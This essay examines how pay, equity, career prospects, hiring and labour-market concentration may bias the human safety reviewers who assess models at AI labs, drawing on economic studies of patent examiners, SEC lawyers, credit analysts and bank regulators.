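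These rules don't ban equity. European Union law even requires larger banks to pay certain senior staff, including senior control staff, at least half of their bonuses in shares or similar instruments. This makes some sense at a bank with many businesses, because a risk officer who oversees one trading desk can own shares in the whole bank without gaining much from any trade she approves.

OpenAI and Anthropic are less diversified than a bank. A single flagship model can affect the value of the whole company, so the value of a reviewer's shares can depend heavily on the model they are reviewing. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is more like a bank because it also earns money from search advertising and other businesses, so a delayed model would probably have a smaller effect on its share price.

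To apply the banks' principle properly, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore need stricter rules than the banks have. They could pay reviewers a fixed cash salary, or replace their equity with a broad fund of shares in other industries. A board committee could set that pay without consulting the managers whose models the reviewers assess. Reviewers would still need a guarantee of keeping any deferred pay if leadership dismissed them, because in the worked example the risk of losing it costs them more than the fall in the share price.

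## Do promotion prospects and future jobs change what a reviewer reports?

A reviewer with a fixed cash salary and no shares may still want a promotion or a better job elsewhere. There is little direct evidence on how these hopes affect safety reviews at AI labs. But economists have tracked patent examiners, credit-rating analysts, government lawyers and bank regulators who left for other jobs, and compared their earlier decisions with those of colleagues who stayed. Some of those who left had been lenient towards the organisations that later hired them, while others had been tougher than their colleagues.

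### Where safety staff go next

An employee who assesses AI models can be promoted within her lab, join a rival, or move to a nonprofit or government institute that tests models from outside. Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to start a nonprofit and later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang joined OpenAI from outside testing organisations.

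It is hard to say how common each move is. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI, but that figure covers engineers in general, and safety staff may behave differently.

Promotion inside a lab is even harder to study. None of the three main labs is known to publish its criteria for promoting safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical employees the same title, "member of technical staff", so outsiders can't easily see who has been promoted. OpenAI has moved two heads of Preparedness, Mądry and Scandinaro, into other research jobs. If colleagues saw these as better jobs, they may have concluded that they would have to leave safety work to advance. But the moves may not have been promotions, and two cases are too few to establish that OpenAI has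 such a policy.

A lab that wanted to reward good reviewing would also find it hard to measure, because a reviewer can't point to an accident that didn't happen the way an engineer can point to a model she helped to release. Accuracy is easier to judge in credit rating, but even there it isn't the only thing that affects promotion. Between 2002 and 2011 the rating agency Moody's was more likely to promote analysts whose ratings of companies proved accurate, but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. The companies Moody's rates pay its fees, so it had a reason to discourage downgrades, even by analysts who were usually right.

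### Going easy on a future employer

There are two rival predictions about how the prospect of a future job affects a reviewer. She may go easy on an organisation she hopes will hire her, or she may be strict to show employers how good she is.

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many leave to work for the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions across firms, adjusting for some firms filing better applications than others. An examiner was about 8.5 percentage points more likely to approve an application from a firm that later hired her, an increase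 of roughly 13%. The difference was as high as 11.9 points in comparisons with fewer controls.

This could have an innocent explanation. An examiner might see good applications from a firm, grant them, and later apply to work there because it had impressed her. Several other results make this less likely:

- Examiners who left were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices near the one that did. Within the same postal district, the difference was about 5 points.
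- They granted more patents to firms near the universities where they had studied, which is where they tended to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't do this.
- The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Firms took on three times as many examiners in 2005, when the economy was growing well, as in 2009.
- Other patents later cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

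The office assigns applications within each speciality roughly at random, so examiners couldn't have picked easy cases from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal. An examiner may avoid annoying a firm she might later want to join.

Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, also seem to favour future employers. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before changing jobs, these analysts gave their future employers inflated ratings compared with those from other agencies, which should also have noticed if the companies were becoming safer. The researchers found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies, so general leniency doesn't explain the higher ratings.

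Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the inflation was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). A bias of that size would rarely change the assessment of an AI model that was clearly safe or clearly dangerous. It could matter for a model close to a danger threshold, where reviewers also have the most discretion.

### Being strict to show skill

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, often leave for private firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether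 the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

Lawyers who left for firms that specialised in SEC cases had been tougher than their colleagues. The researchers ranked firms by how often they defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had cases with 28% higher damages than those who joined a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

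The best lawyers may simply have won more and got better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that everyone who left for a good job should then have been tough, but they found the pattern only among lawyers who joined specialist firms. This isn't conclusive, because those firms may be better at spotting the strongest SEC lawyers. For someone worried about lax enforcement, though, it may not matter much whether the prospect of these jobs attracted able lawyers to the SEC or made ordinary ones try harder.

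There were also some signs of leniency. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The data also covered only cases that the SEC had filed, so they would not show whether a lawyer had done a firm a favour by letting a case drop before it reached court.

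Both predictions can be right about the same people. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied 245 Moody's analysts who rated complex securities put together by investment banks. She measured their accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected the 24,406 ratings they issued between 2000 and 2009. Prestigious banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average. She also estimated how the prospect of a bank job affected analysts' work, using changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of analysts who had joined Moody's in the same year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of getting such a job improved accuracy by 38–44%.

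But Kempf also found that an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank, while optimism in general didn't help. An ambitious analyst therefore did best by being accurate about most banks and generous to the one she wanted to join. Someone who checked only her average record would have missed this bias.

The evidence on bank regulators is less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. A rise of one standard deviation in severe enforcement orders went with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in a yearly exit rate of around 3%. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, exits should have fallen. Strict enforcement also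 went with a much larger rise in the flow of people into regulation.

Lucca and colleagues think regulators may benefit from strict or complicated rules because they can later sell their knowledge of those rules. They call their own test "naïve", and it does have two weaknesses. Banks facing severe orders need people who understand regulation, so they may hire more former regulators whether or not those people were strict. A rise in the total number of regulators leaving could also hide favours that individual regulators did for particular banks.

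### Why the results differ

The effect of promotion prospects and future jobs depends partly on how much a reviewer can decide without anyone noticing. By law, a supervisor has to check every junior patent examiner's decision. But according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, supervisors have their own cases to handle and are rewarded for their unit's output, so they mostly approve what they get. An examiner can therefore do a law firm a favour that her managers are unlikely to question, and the firm will know who did it because her name is on the cover page of each letter.

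An SEC lawyer has less freedom to do private favours, because SEC staff work closely together and several levels of the organisation review their work, as Cox and Thomas (2019) point out in *Revolving Elites*. They worry more about the officials who set the agenda. If a division head comes to believe that some kind of misconduct isn't worth pursuing, her staff may never open those cases, and colleagues would then have nothing to review. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly reports that published research is more favourable about the revolving door at some agencies than at others.

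What the new employer wants also matters. A law firm that files patents gains directly when an examiner approves its applications. A firm that defends clients against the SEC gains from hiring someone who knows how to build a strong case, so an SEC lawyer with a reputation for weak cases would be less attractive to it. The firm also isn't usually the defendant, so a tough SEC lawyer hasn't harmed it directly.

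Career incentives are most likely to distort a reviewer's reports when she seeks promotion inside a lab, because the lab that could reward her also owns the model she is judging. Kempf's analysts faced a similar conflict when they rated the bank they hoped to join. If nobody can check the reviewer's accuracy, her managers may instead reward her for agreeing with them, as in the yes-men model.

Review by colleagues should make it difficult for a safety reviewer to falsify a result. Early decisions are more open to influence, as they are at the SEC. A manager who decides which dangers to test for, or how long the tests should run, can make a model look safer without altering any results.

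A reviewer who hopes to join a rival lab has different incentives. An OpenAI reviewer who wants to work at Anthropic doesn't improve her chances by reviewing OpenAI's models leniently, and a well-argued warning might impress Anthropic, but only if Anthropic can see it. SEC cases and credit ratings are public, but much of a lab reviewer's work is confidential, so the incentive to show skill is probably weaker than it was for SEC lawyers and credit analysts. Publishing assessments with their authors' names would strengthen that incentive.

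Outside evaluators have more public work to show, but the labs they test are also among their most likely future employers and can pay far more. For comparison, a patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, and a patent lawyer could start at $160,000. Average stock pay at OpenAI is about nine times that starting salary. An evaluator on a nonprofit or government salary may therefore have far more to gain from staying on good terms with a lab than the examiners had from pleasing law firms.

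### Cooling-off rules

The obvious remedy is to make people wait before they join an organisation they have checked. The best-known American rule of this kind, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers auditors. An accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another top accounting officer worked for the firm on the company's audit in the year before the new audit began. The SEC extended the rule to other people who oversee a company's financial reporting. In practice, the firm has to complete one annual audit without an auditor before she can take such a job at the company.

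The rule disqualifies the auditor's old firm but doesn't forbid her to change jobs, so a company that wants to keep that firm as its auditor has a reason to delay appointing her. American rules for government officials restrict the individual instead. Lucca and colleagues describe a one-year ban on bank regulators taking pay from an institution they supervised. Former senior SEC officials face a weaker restriction. After Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he couldn't personally appear before the SEC for its clients for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* notes that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes.

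Copying the auditors' rule for AI would let a lab get rid of an inconvenient assessor by making one of the assessor's employees a generous offer. If OpenAI hired a METR employee to a senior safety post, METR would have to stop assessing OpenAI for a year. Public companies could do the same to their auditors, but they have to announce a change of auditor, which gives investors a chance to ask why. An AI version of the rule would need similar publicity, or a guarantee that an equally independent assessor would take over.

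A ban on the individual avoids this problem but may make it harder to recruit. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think their results alone justify a ban, because good people might avoid the patent office if they couldn't use their experience afterwards, and those who joined might work less hard. Regulators already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that about 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. They also found that better-educated staff left sooner.

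Kempf suggests that a narrow rule, barring analysts only from joining organisations they have recently rated, would reduce their effort less than a broad ban. This makes sense in banking, where there are many employers. An analyst who could work for 20 banks and has recently rated deals for two would still have 18 to choose from. An evaluator who could work for five AI labs and has tested models from four in the past year would have one left. With so few employers, the narrow rule is nearly as severe as the broad one for the most experienced evaluators.

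Someone would therefore have to pay evaluators during the cooling-off period, or accept that fewer experts will take the job. OpenAI has its own cooling-off terms for outside assessors. A year's paid leave seems reasonable for an evaluator who tests every major lab, because it removes the prospect of an immediate job offer, although she could still hope for one a year later.

Applying the same rule to a lab's own reviewers could backfire. If an OpenAI reviewer had to wait a year before joining Anthropic, she would depend more on the managers whose model she was assessing and would care more about being promoted there. A better rule would stop her from moving from the safety unit to a product team whose model she had just reviewed, but let her join a rival.

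## Who hires safety staff, and who chooses to apply?

Pay and career prospects influence people who already work in a safety unit, but the unit's opinions also depend on who joined and who left. Even if leadership offered no favours and punished nobody, the unit could come to agree with it because the people who disagreed had resigned or never applied.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider is best known for arguing that an organisation's character depends on who applies to it, whom it picks and who stays. In *People Management in Work Organizations* (2020), he advises companies to look for people who fit the job, the way the company works and its senior leaders' goals. This advice is sensible for a carmaker but riskier for a safety unit, because a candidate who fits the leaders' goals well may be less likely to obstruct them.

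The evidence for Schneider's idea that people seek out organisations that suit them is mixed. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and asked them to accept one. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured, which the researchers considered weak support for the idea. The experiment didn't cover who stays, and opinions about AI risk may affect the choice of employer more than general psychological needs do, since someone who thinks the labs are reckless has a reason not to apply to one.

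A safety unit's mix of views can change even if the lab hires even-handedly, because some groups may leave at higher rates than others. Consider a hypothetical unit of 100 reviewers, with 50 optimists, who mostly share leadership's view of the risks, and 50 sceptics, who think the risks are greater. Each year 10% of the optimists and 30% of the sceptics leave, and the lab fills every vacancy.

| | Sceptics if half of recruits are sceptics | Sceptics if a quarter of recruits are sceptics |
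|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 |
| After one year | 45 | 40 |
| After two years | 41 | 33 |
| After three years | 38 | 27 |
| Eventually | 25 | 10 |

If sceptics put the chance that a model is dangerous at 30% and optimists put it at 5%, the average estimate in an evenly split unit starts at 17.5%. If the lab then hires equal numbers of each, the average eventually falls to about 11%, even though nobody has changed their mind. To keep the unit evenly split, the lab would have to fill three of every four vacancies with sceptics, which few managers would do unintentionally.

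Safety units could also drift towards scepticism, since optimists may find it easier to move to product teams and sceptics may stay because they think the work is urgent. No lab is known to publish figures that would show which way units drift. From outside, a unit that has lost its sceptics looks much like one whose sceptics have adopted leadership's view. Telling the two apart would require surveying the same people about their views over several years, including after they left.

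### Who picks the reviewers

A lab's leadership makes the most important safety appointments. At OpenAI, these include the members of the Safety Advisory Group and the executive in charge of the safety teams. A head of safety usually helps choose the rest of the unit, so the choice of head can affect many other hires.

Many junior recruits come through training fellowships. MATS, an independent programme, pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, some of whom work at the labs. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which outsiders do research with its staff for several months. These programmes let a lab see how someone works before offering her a permanent job, which is far more informative than an interview. The lab also learns how she argues and what she worries about, so it can select for opinions as well as ability, perhaps without meaning to.

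Fellowships could also counteract a lab's preference for people who agree with it, since many applicants apply because they are worried about AI. But the field is small, and the outside organisations that assess the labs recruit from the same circles. If a lab's reviewers and its outside assessors trained under the same few mentors, they may overlook the same dangers.

### Two missions that sound alike

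Employers have a good reason to want staff who believe in what they are doing. The economists Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model a manager and a worker who both want a project to succeed. The worker's effort determines the chance of success, and the manager can't observe the effort, so he offers a bonus for success. Let π be the value of success to the manager and θ the satisfaction it gives the worker. If she has no attractive job offers elsewhere and θ is smaller than π, the best bonus for the manager is

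b = (π − θ) / 2

and the chance of success is (π + θ) / 2. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the manager. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. One who values success at 0.2 for its own sake gets a bonus of only 0.2 but succeeds 40% of the time. If rival employers pay well, the manager has to offer more, but commitment still earns him a discount.

This satisfaction depends on working for someone with the same mission. In the model, managers and workers therefore pair up with people who share their mission, because under any other arrangement some manager and worker would both gain by switching to each other. If a new manager brings a different mission, the existing staff lose motivation until enough of them have been replaced. Besley and Ghatak quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson as saying that one way to change an organisation is to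 recruit professionals who already hold the desired values. A lab's leadership that wanted faster releases could change its safety unit by hiring people who shared that aim, without overruling anyone.

Someone may join a lab's safety unit because she wants to prevent the release of dangerous models, whoever makes them, or because she wants that lab to win the race, thinking its rivals are less careful. Both kinds of applicant can truthfully tell an interviewer that they care about safety, and they would agree about most of the work.

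Reviewers with these two missions would disagree when caution could make the lab lose its lead. Suppose a test gives an unclear result, repeating it properly would take two months, and a rival is about to release a similar model. A reviewer with the first mission would ask for the two months. One with the second might sincerely think that falling behind was the greater danger. She would be a better match for leaders who think the same way, and by Besley and Ghatak's reasoning she would work harder for less money. But their model measures how often a shared project succeeds, and a safety unit sometimes has to tell leaders to stop their project.

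### When a biased checker works harder

In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), Canice Prendergast, who also devised the yes-men model, argues that an organisation can do better with checkers who don't share its preferences. His checkers are public officials who decide whether a client receives some benefit. Their pay depends little on how well they do this, so they work hard only if they care about what happens to the client.

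Caring about the client helps only if the client wants an accurate decision. A 2004 draft of the paper gives the example of a patient who wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so a sympathetic doctor has a reason to diagnose him carefully. A tax cheat would prefer a careless inspector, so the tax office should hire inspectors who dislike cheats.

At a lab, the client is the team that wants its model approved. Let G be what the team gains when the reviewer approves a safe model instead of wrongly refusing it, and B what it gains when she approves a dangerous model instead of rightly refusing it. Let r be the chance that someone corrects a wrongful refusal, and a the chance that someone corrects a wrongful approval. The team benefits from a careful reviewer only if

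G(1 − r) > B(1 − a)

Suppose the team loses 10 (G) from a wrongful refusal and gains 8 (B) from a wrongful approval. If mistakes are never corrected, the team wants accurate reviews, and a reviewer who wishes it well will work hard. Now suppose appeals to the chief executive overturn half of wrongful refusals, while only one wrongful approval in ten is caught in time. The expected loss falls to 5 and the expected gain to 7.2. The team now benefits from careless reviews, because it can appeal the mistakes that hurt it and keep quiet about the rest. A reviewer who is suspicious of the team would then work harder than one who wishes it well.

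The second case seems closer to the situation at a lab. A product manager knows when a reviewer has blocked his model and can complain the same day, but the public rarely learns enough to challenge an approval. This is a good argument for hiring sceptics. But Prendergast assumes that whoever hires the reviewers wants correct decisions. At a lab, the leaders who appoint reviewers also want the model released, so they may prefer a reviewer who would work less hard to find problems. He also assumes that officials pass on whatever they find. A suspicious reviewer with soft evidence could exaggerate it, which would make her bias more harmful than in his model.

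Prendergast's draft shows that when employers can't tell what applicants want, the job may attract both people who strongly share the employer's aims and people who want to frustrate them, while those with moderate views stay away. Very high pay weakens this effect by attracting everyone, including people with little interest in the work. Given what OpenAI and Anthropic pay, their safety units may have fewer zealots and saboteurs than the model predicts, and more people who just want a good job.

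### Should people who fear AI join a lab?

Prendergast also considers a pacifist deciding whether to join an army in wartime. He might join if he cares only about how many people die, since he would shoot fewer people than whoever took his place, but he would stay home if he cares about his own part in the killing. People who think AI labs endanger the world face a similar choice about whether to work at one.

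People who favour joining say that safety staff can influence decisions and learn things that outsiders can't. Developers may take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about them. An employee can also document her objections, blow the whistle on serious misconduct, and already be there if leadership becomes more receptive.

Opponents answer that much of this work is close to ceremonial. They say respected safety researchers make a lab look responsible and help it recruit, while the company drops any safety commitment that becomes expensive. In their view, employees either find ways to justify each new decision or leave. Some opponents would be more sympathetic if safety staff blew the whistle. Several have spoken publicly about their labs, though mostly after leaving.

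One defender of working at a lab argued that companies mind delays much more than giving up resources. A lab might object to giving 5% of its computing power to safety research, but it would still release its models on time, and the researchers could do a great deal with that much. A critic replied that safety staff who never delay anything mainly give the company good publicity.

The defender's argument is fairly convincing for researchers, whose results may be useful no matter who funds them. It is much weaker for reviewers in a safety unit, because delaying releases is part of their job. The critics' description fits someone who joins a unit that leadership has never allowed to delay a model.

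Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic despite some of these worries. When Adam Scholl raised the conflict of interest that equity creates, Carlsmith said he did not want his decisions at Anthropic to make a catastrophe more likely. He added that the company's stated mission is roughly to do what is best for the world with AI, so avoiding such decisions was in a sense every employee's job. That view could make it easier for staff to raise concerns, since objecting would not be disloyal, but it could also make it easier to assume that whatever helps Anthropic helps the world.

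Carlsmith planned to review his decision to accept equity with colleagues, friends and advisers. But the job may change the judgement he would use in that review, and his colleagues also chose to work there. Prendergast thinks his own model has a serious problem if a job shapes the preferences of the people who do it. Before starting, a new recruit could partly guard against this by writing down what would make her resign and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

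### The Pacing the Frontier letter

No lab is known to publish a survey of what its safety staff believe now. The largest public evidence is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of several labs published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary and weren't asking for one immediately.

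In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the blogger Simon Willison. By contrast, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees signed a 2024 letter about the confidentiality agreements that stopped them voicing concerns, six of them anonymously.

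This doesn't show that staff had become a hundred times more willing to challenge their employers, because signing the new letter was a poor test of whether a reviewer would disagree with leadership. The 2024 letter criticised the companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new one, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Even without signing, Sam Altman made his opinion known on a podcast, where he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

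Signatories also meant different things by the statement. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Leo Gao thought humanity's survival depended on one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to machines replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was right because it attracted more signatures.

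The share of staff who signed is uncertain too. Thezvi reproduced one estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The last figure is especially rough because the signatories from Google included people outside Google DeepMind, such as a security executive at Google Cloud. We also can't assume that employees who didn't sign were opposed. Some may never have seen the letter, some may have feared being identified, and others may have wanted an immediate slowdown and found the request too weak.

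Above all, the signatories aren't a sample of safety staff. They include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, and many technical employees gave no job title or only "member of technical staff". If Anthropic had 300 safety employees, its signatories could include nearly all of them or only a few dozen.

The list may become more useful with time, because 867 people on it gave their names. A researcher could check in a year how many still work at the same lab, and compare them with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign. At least two signatories, Jacob Coxon and Jasmine Wang, had left their labs by early October. That means little by itself, because about 20 of the original signatories would have left in those ten weeks if only 10% changed jobs each year.

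## What happens to safety staff when one organisation employs most of them?

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he publicly criticised its leadership and then took up similar research at Anthropic. He could do both because another company was willing to hire him. If one organisation had employed nearly everyone in his field, he might have had to choose between keeping quiet and changing careers.

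Economists call a labour market with a single employer a monopsony. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* notes that such markets are rare, but the modern theory also covers markets with several employers, as long as most workers would stay after a pay cut.

### How a sole employer sets pay

If an employer pays everyone in the same job the same salary and has to raise that salary to attract one more worker, the existing staff get the rise too. The extra worker therefore costs more than her own pay.

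How much more depends on e, the elasticity of labour supply. This is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. Let w be the salary and L the number of staff. Hiring one more person means raising the salary by w/(eL), and giving that rise to all L existing staff costs w/e. The total cost of the extra worker is

w + w/e

The employer keeps hiring until this cost equals V, the value of what an extra worker produces. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

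w = V × e / (1 + e)

Suppose a lab has 100 reviewers on $400,000 each, and e, the elasticity of labour supply to the lab, is 4. Hiring one more increases the staff by 1%, so the salary has to go up by 0.25%, or $1,000. Raising the existing reviewers' pay costs $100,000, so the new reviewer costs the lab about $500,000 including her salary. The lab hires her only if her work is worth that much to it, and her salary is about 80% of that value. If e were 1, she would get 50%. The American think tank CEPR gives the example of an elasticity of 9, which leads to 90%. With perfect competition e is infinite, because everyone would leave over the smallest pay cut, and workers get the full value of what they produce.

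Some evidence from hospitals suggests that mergers increase employers' power over staff. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt (2021) found that pay grew more slowly for nurses and other skilled staff after mergers that left a local area with far fewer hospital employers. They found no such effect for unskilled workers, who can more easily find jobs outside hospitals. This suggests that people with the most specialised skills lose the most when employers merge, although AI researchers can move further for work than most nurses, and the study measured pay, not freedom to speak.

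### Silence as a pay cut

An employer can use the same power to make working conditions worse. Suppose the typical reviewer would dislike a ban on talking to outside researchers as much as a 5% pay cut. If e is 4, the employer would lose about 20% of its reviewers by imposing the ban. If e is 1, it would lose about 5%, which leadership might accept in exchange for silence. The same reasoning applies to narrowing the work, for example by moving staff from testing whether a model deceives people to improving its content filters. The reviewers who leave are likely to be those who cared most about openness, so those who remain will probably object less to the next restriction.

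High pay doesn't protect reviewers from this, and may make it worse. A reviewer on $400,000 with an offer of $390,000 from a similar lab will accept restrictions only if they bother her less than losing $10,000 a year. If her best alternative is a university job at $150,000, she may accept restrictions that bother her as much as losing $250,000 a year. A sole employer that raised her salary would widen the gap. So generous pay at such an organisation would be weak evidence that its staff felt able to speak.

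### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might otherwise leave. Loyalty makes people stay and complain for longer.

When critics can leave, an organisation can also lose pressure to improve. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who would have complained the loudest switched to lorries, so the railways had less reason to improve. OpenAI may have had a similar problem when some of its most worried researchers left for Anthropic and stopped arguing with its leadership from inside. On this view, a sole employer could benefit because its critics would be more likely to stay.

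But safety staff would have little leverage as critics. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, which eased the doubters' consciences but made their objections predictable and easy to discount. They also had no other American government to work for. A sole AI developer could easily come to treat its safety unit the same way, consulting it regularly but rarely following its advice.

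Being able to find another job is not enough to give safety staff leverage, because a threat to resign works only if leadership would mind losing them. OpenAI's leadership must have known that Leike could find another job, yet he said his team had been struggling for compute.

### Where safety researchers work now

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post from September of that year. It estimates that 67 active organisations employed the equivalent of 604 full-time staff on technical AI safety. Grouping its entries by type of employer gives this picture:

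| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Universities | 131 | 22% | Stanford 20, a Cambridge group 15 |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and others | 332 | 55% | METR 31, Apart Research 30, Goodfire 29 |

The figures are rough. The post's author drew on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what they called an intuitive guess. For the labs, the author tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or on understanding how models work internally. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, and others were surprised at how small the lab figures were. The category of nonprofits and start-ups also includes training programmes and shared offices, whose staff don't all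 do research. The post separately estimates that about 500 people do non-technical work such as policy, including 50 at the European AI Office and 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Under a broader definition, the labs have many more safety staff. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, compared with 15 in the post from six months earlier. Hiring during those months is unlikely to explain most of the difference. The larger figure may include people who moderate content or write policy, but the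 summary doesn't define safety work.

Adding the 373 people at the labs to the 514 outside them in the earlier post would put the labs' share at about 42%. This is only a rough upper figure, because the two counts use different definitions and dates. Even so, no single employer comes close to employing most of the field. OpenAI's 200 staff would be about 23% of the combined total, and the UK AI Security Institute, the largest employer in the narrower count, has 8%.

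Some reviewers have fewer alternative employers than headcounts suggest. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) argues that few organisations outside a handful of frontier labs and academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work at production speed. Published research is also concentrated. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities, and found that the companies' work on safety and reliability had far more total citations. Citations partly reflect fame, but the gap suggests that someone who wants to do influential work has reasons to prefer a lab. Among new AI PhDs generally, the share taking jobs in industry instead of academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025).

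For now the labs compete hard for safety staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August, using figures from the data company Zeki, that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Google DeepMind was hiring about two of these researchers and engineers for each one it lost, down from 12 in 2023. The figures don't separate out safety staff, some of whom also move between labs.

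Noncompete clauses can limit this competition. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months. During that time, those researchers have fewer places to go, however many labs want to hire them. High pay also doesn't prove that competition is strong, because the formula compares pay with what the worker is worth to the employer. If an employee worth $3 million a year to OpenAI is paid $1.5 million, she gets half of what she is worth, the same share as a worker whose employer has an e of 1.

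### If one organisation built AGI

Some people have proposed bringing Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, into a single project, which could be a private company or a state programme. If the four labs in the table merged, the new organisation would employ only 15% of technical safety staff, or around 42% on the broader count. However, it would have a monopoly on access to the most capable models and on the jobs that depend on that access.

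Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the concern that, under a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A rival lab has both, because its researchers understand how such models work and it may gain customers or staff if a competitor turns out to be careless. Forethought adds that a single project could adopt checks on its own power but could later drop them. Competing companies find it harder to drop safeguards if their customers can go elsewhere.

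A reviewer at the single project who thinks leadership is ignoring a dangerous test result could still find work at a university, a nonprofit or a company in another industry. But she could no longer study the most capable models, and if she took the job to make AGI safer, she would be leaving the only project where she could do that directly. That commitment would lower e, so she might accept worse treatment than a colleague who cared only about money.

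Outsiders would also struggle to judge a safety employee's claims. At present, if OpenAI said that a safety measure was impossible, researchers at Anthropic could try it on a similar model, but with only one project there would be no similar model elsewhere. The project could also impose the same confidentiality terms on everyone working at the frontier, and nobody could avoid them by choosing a different lab.

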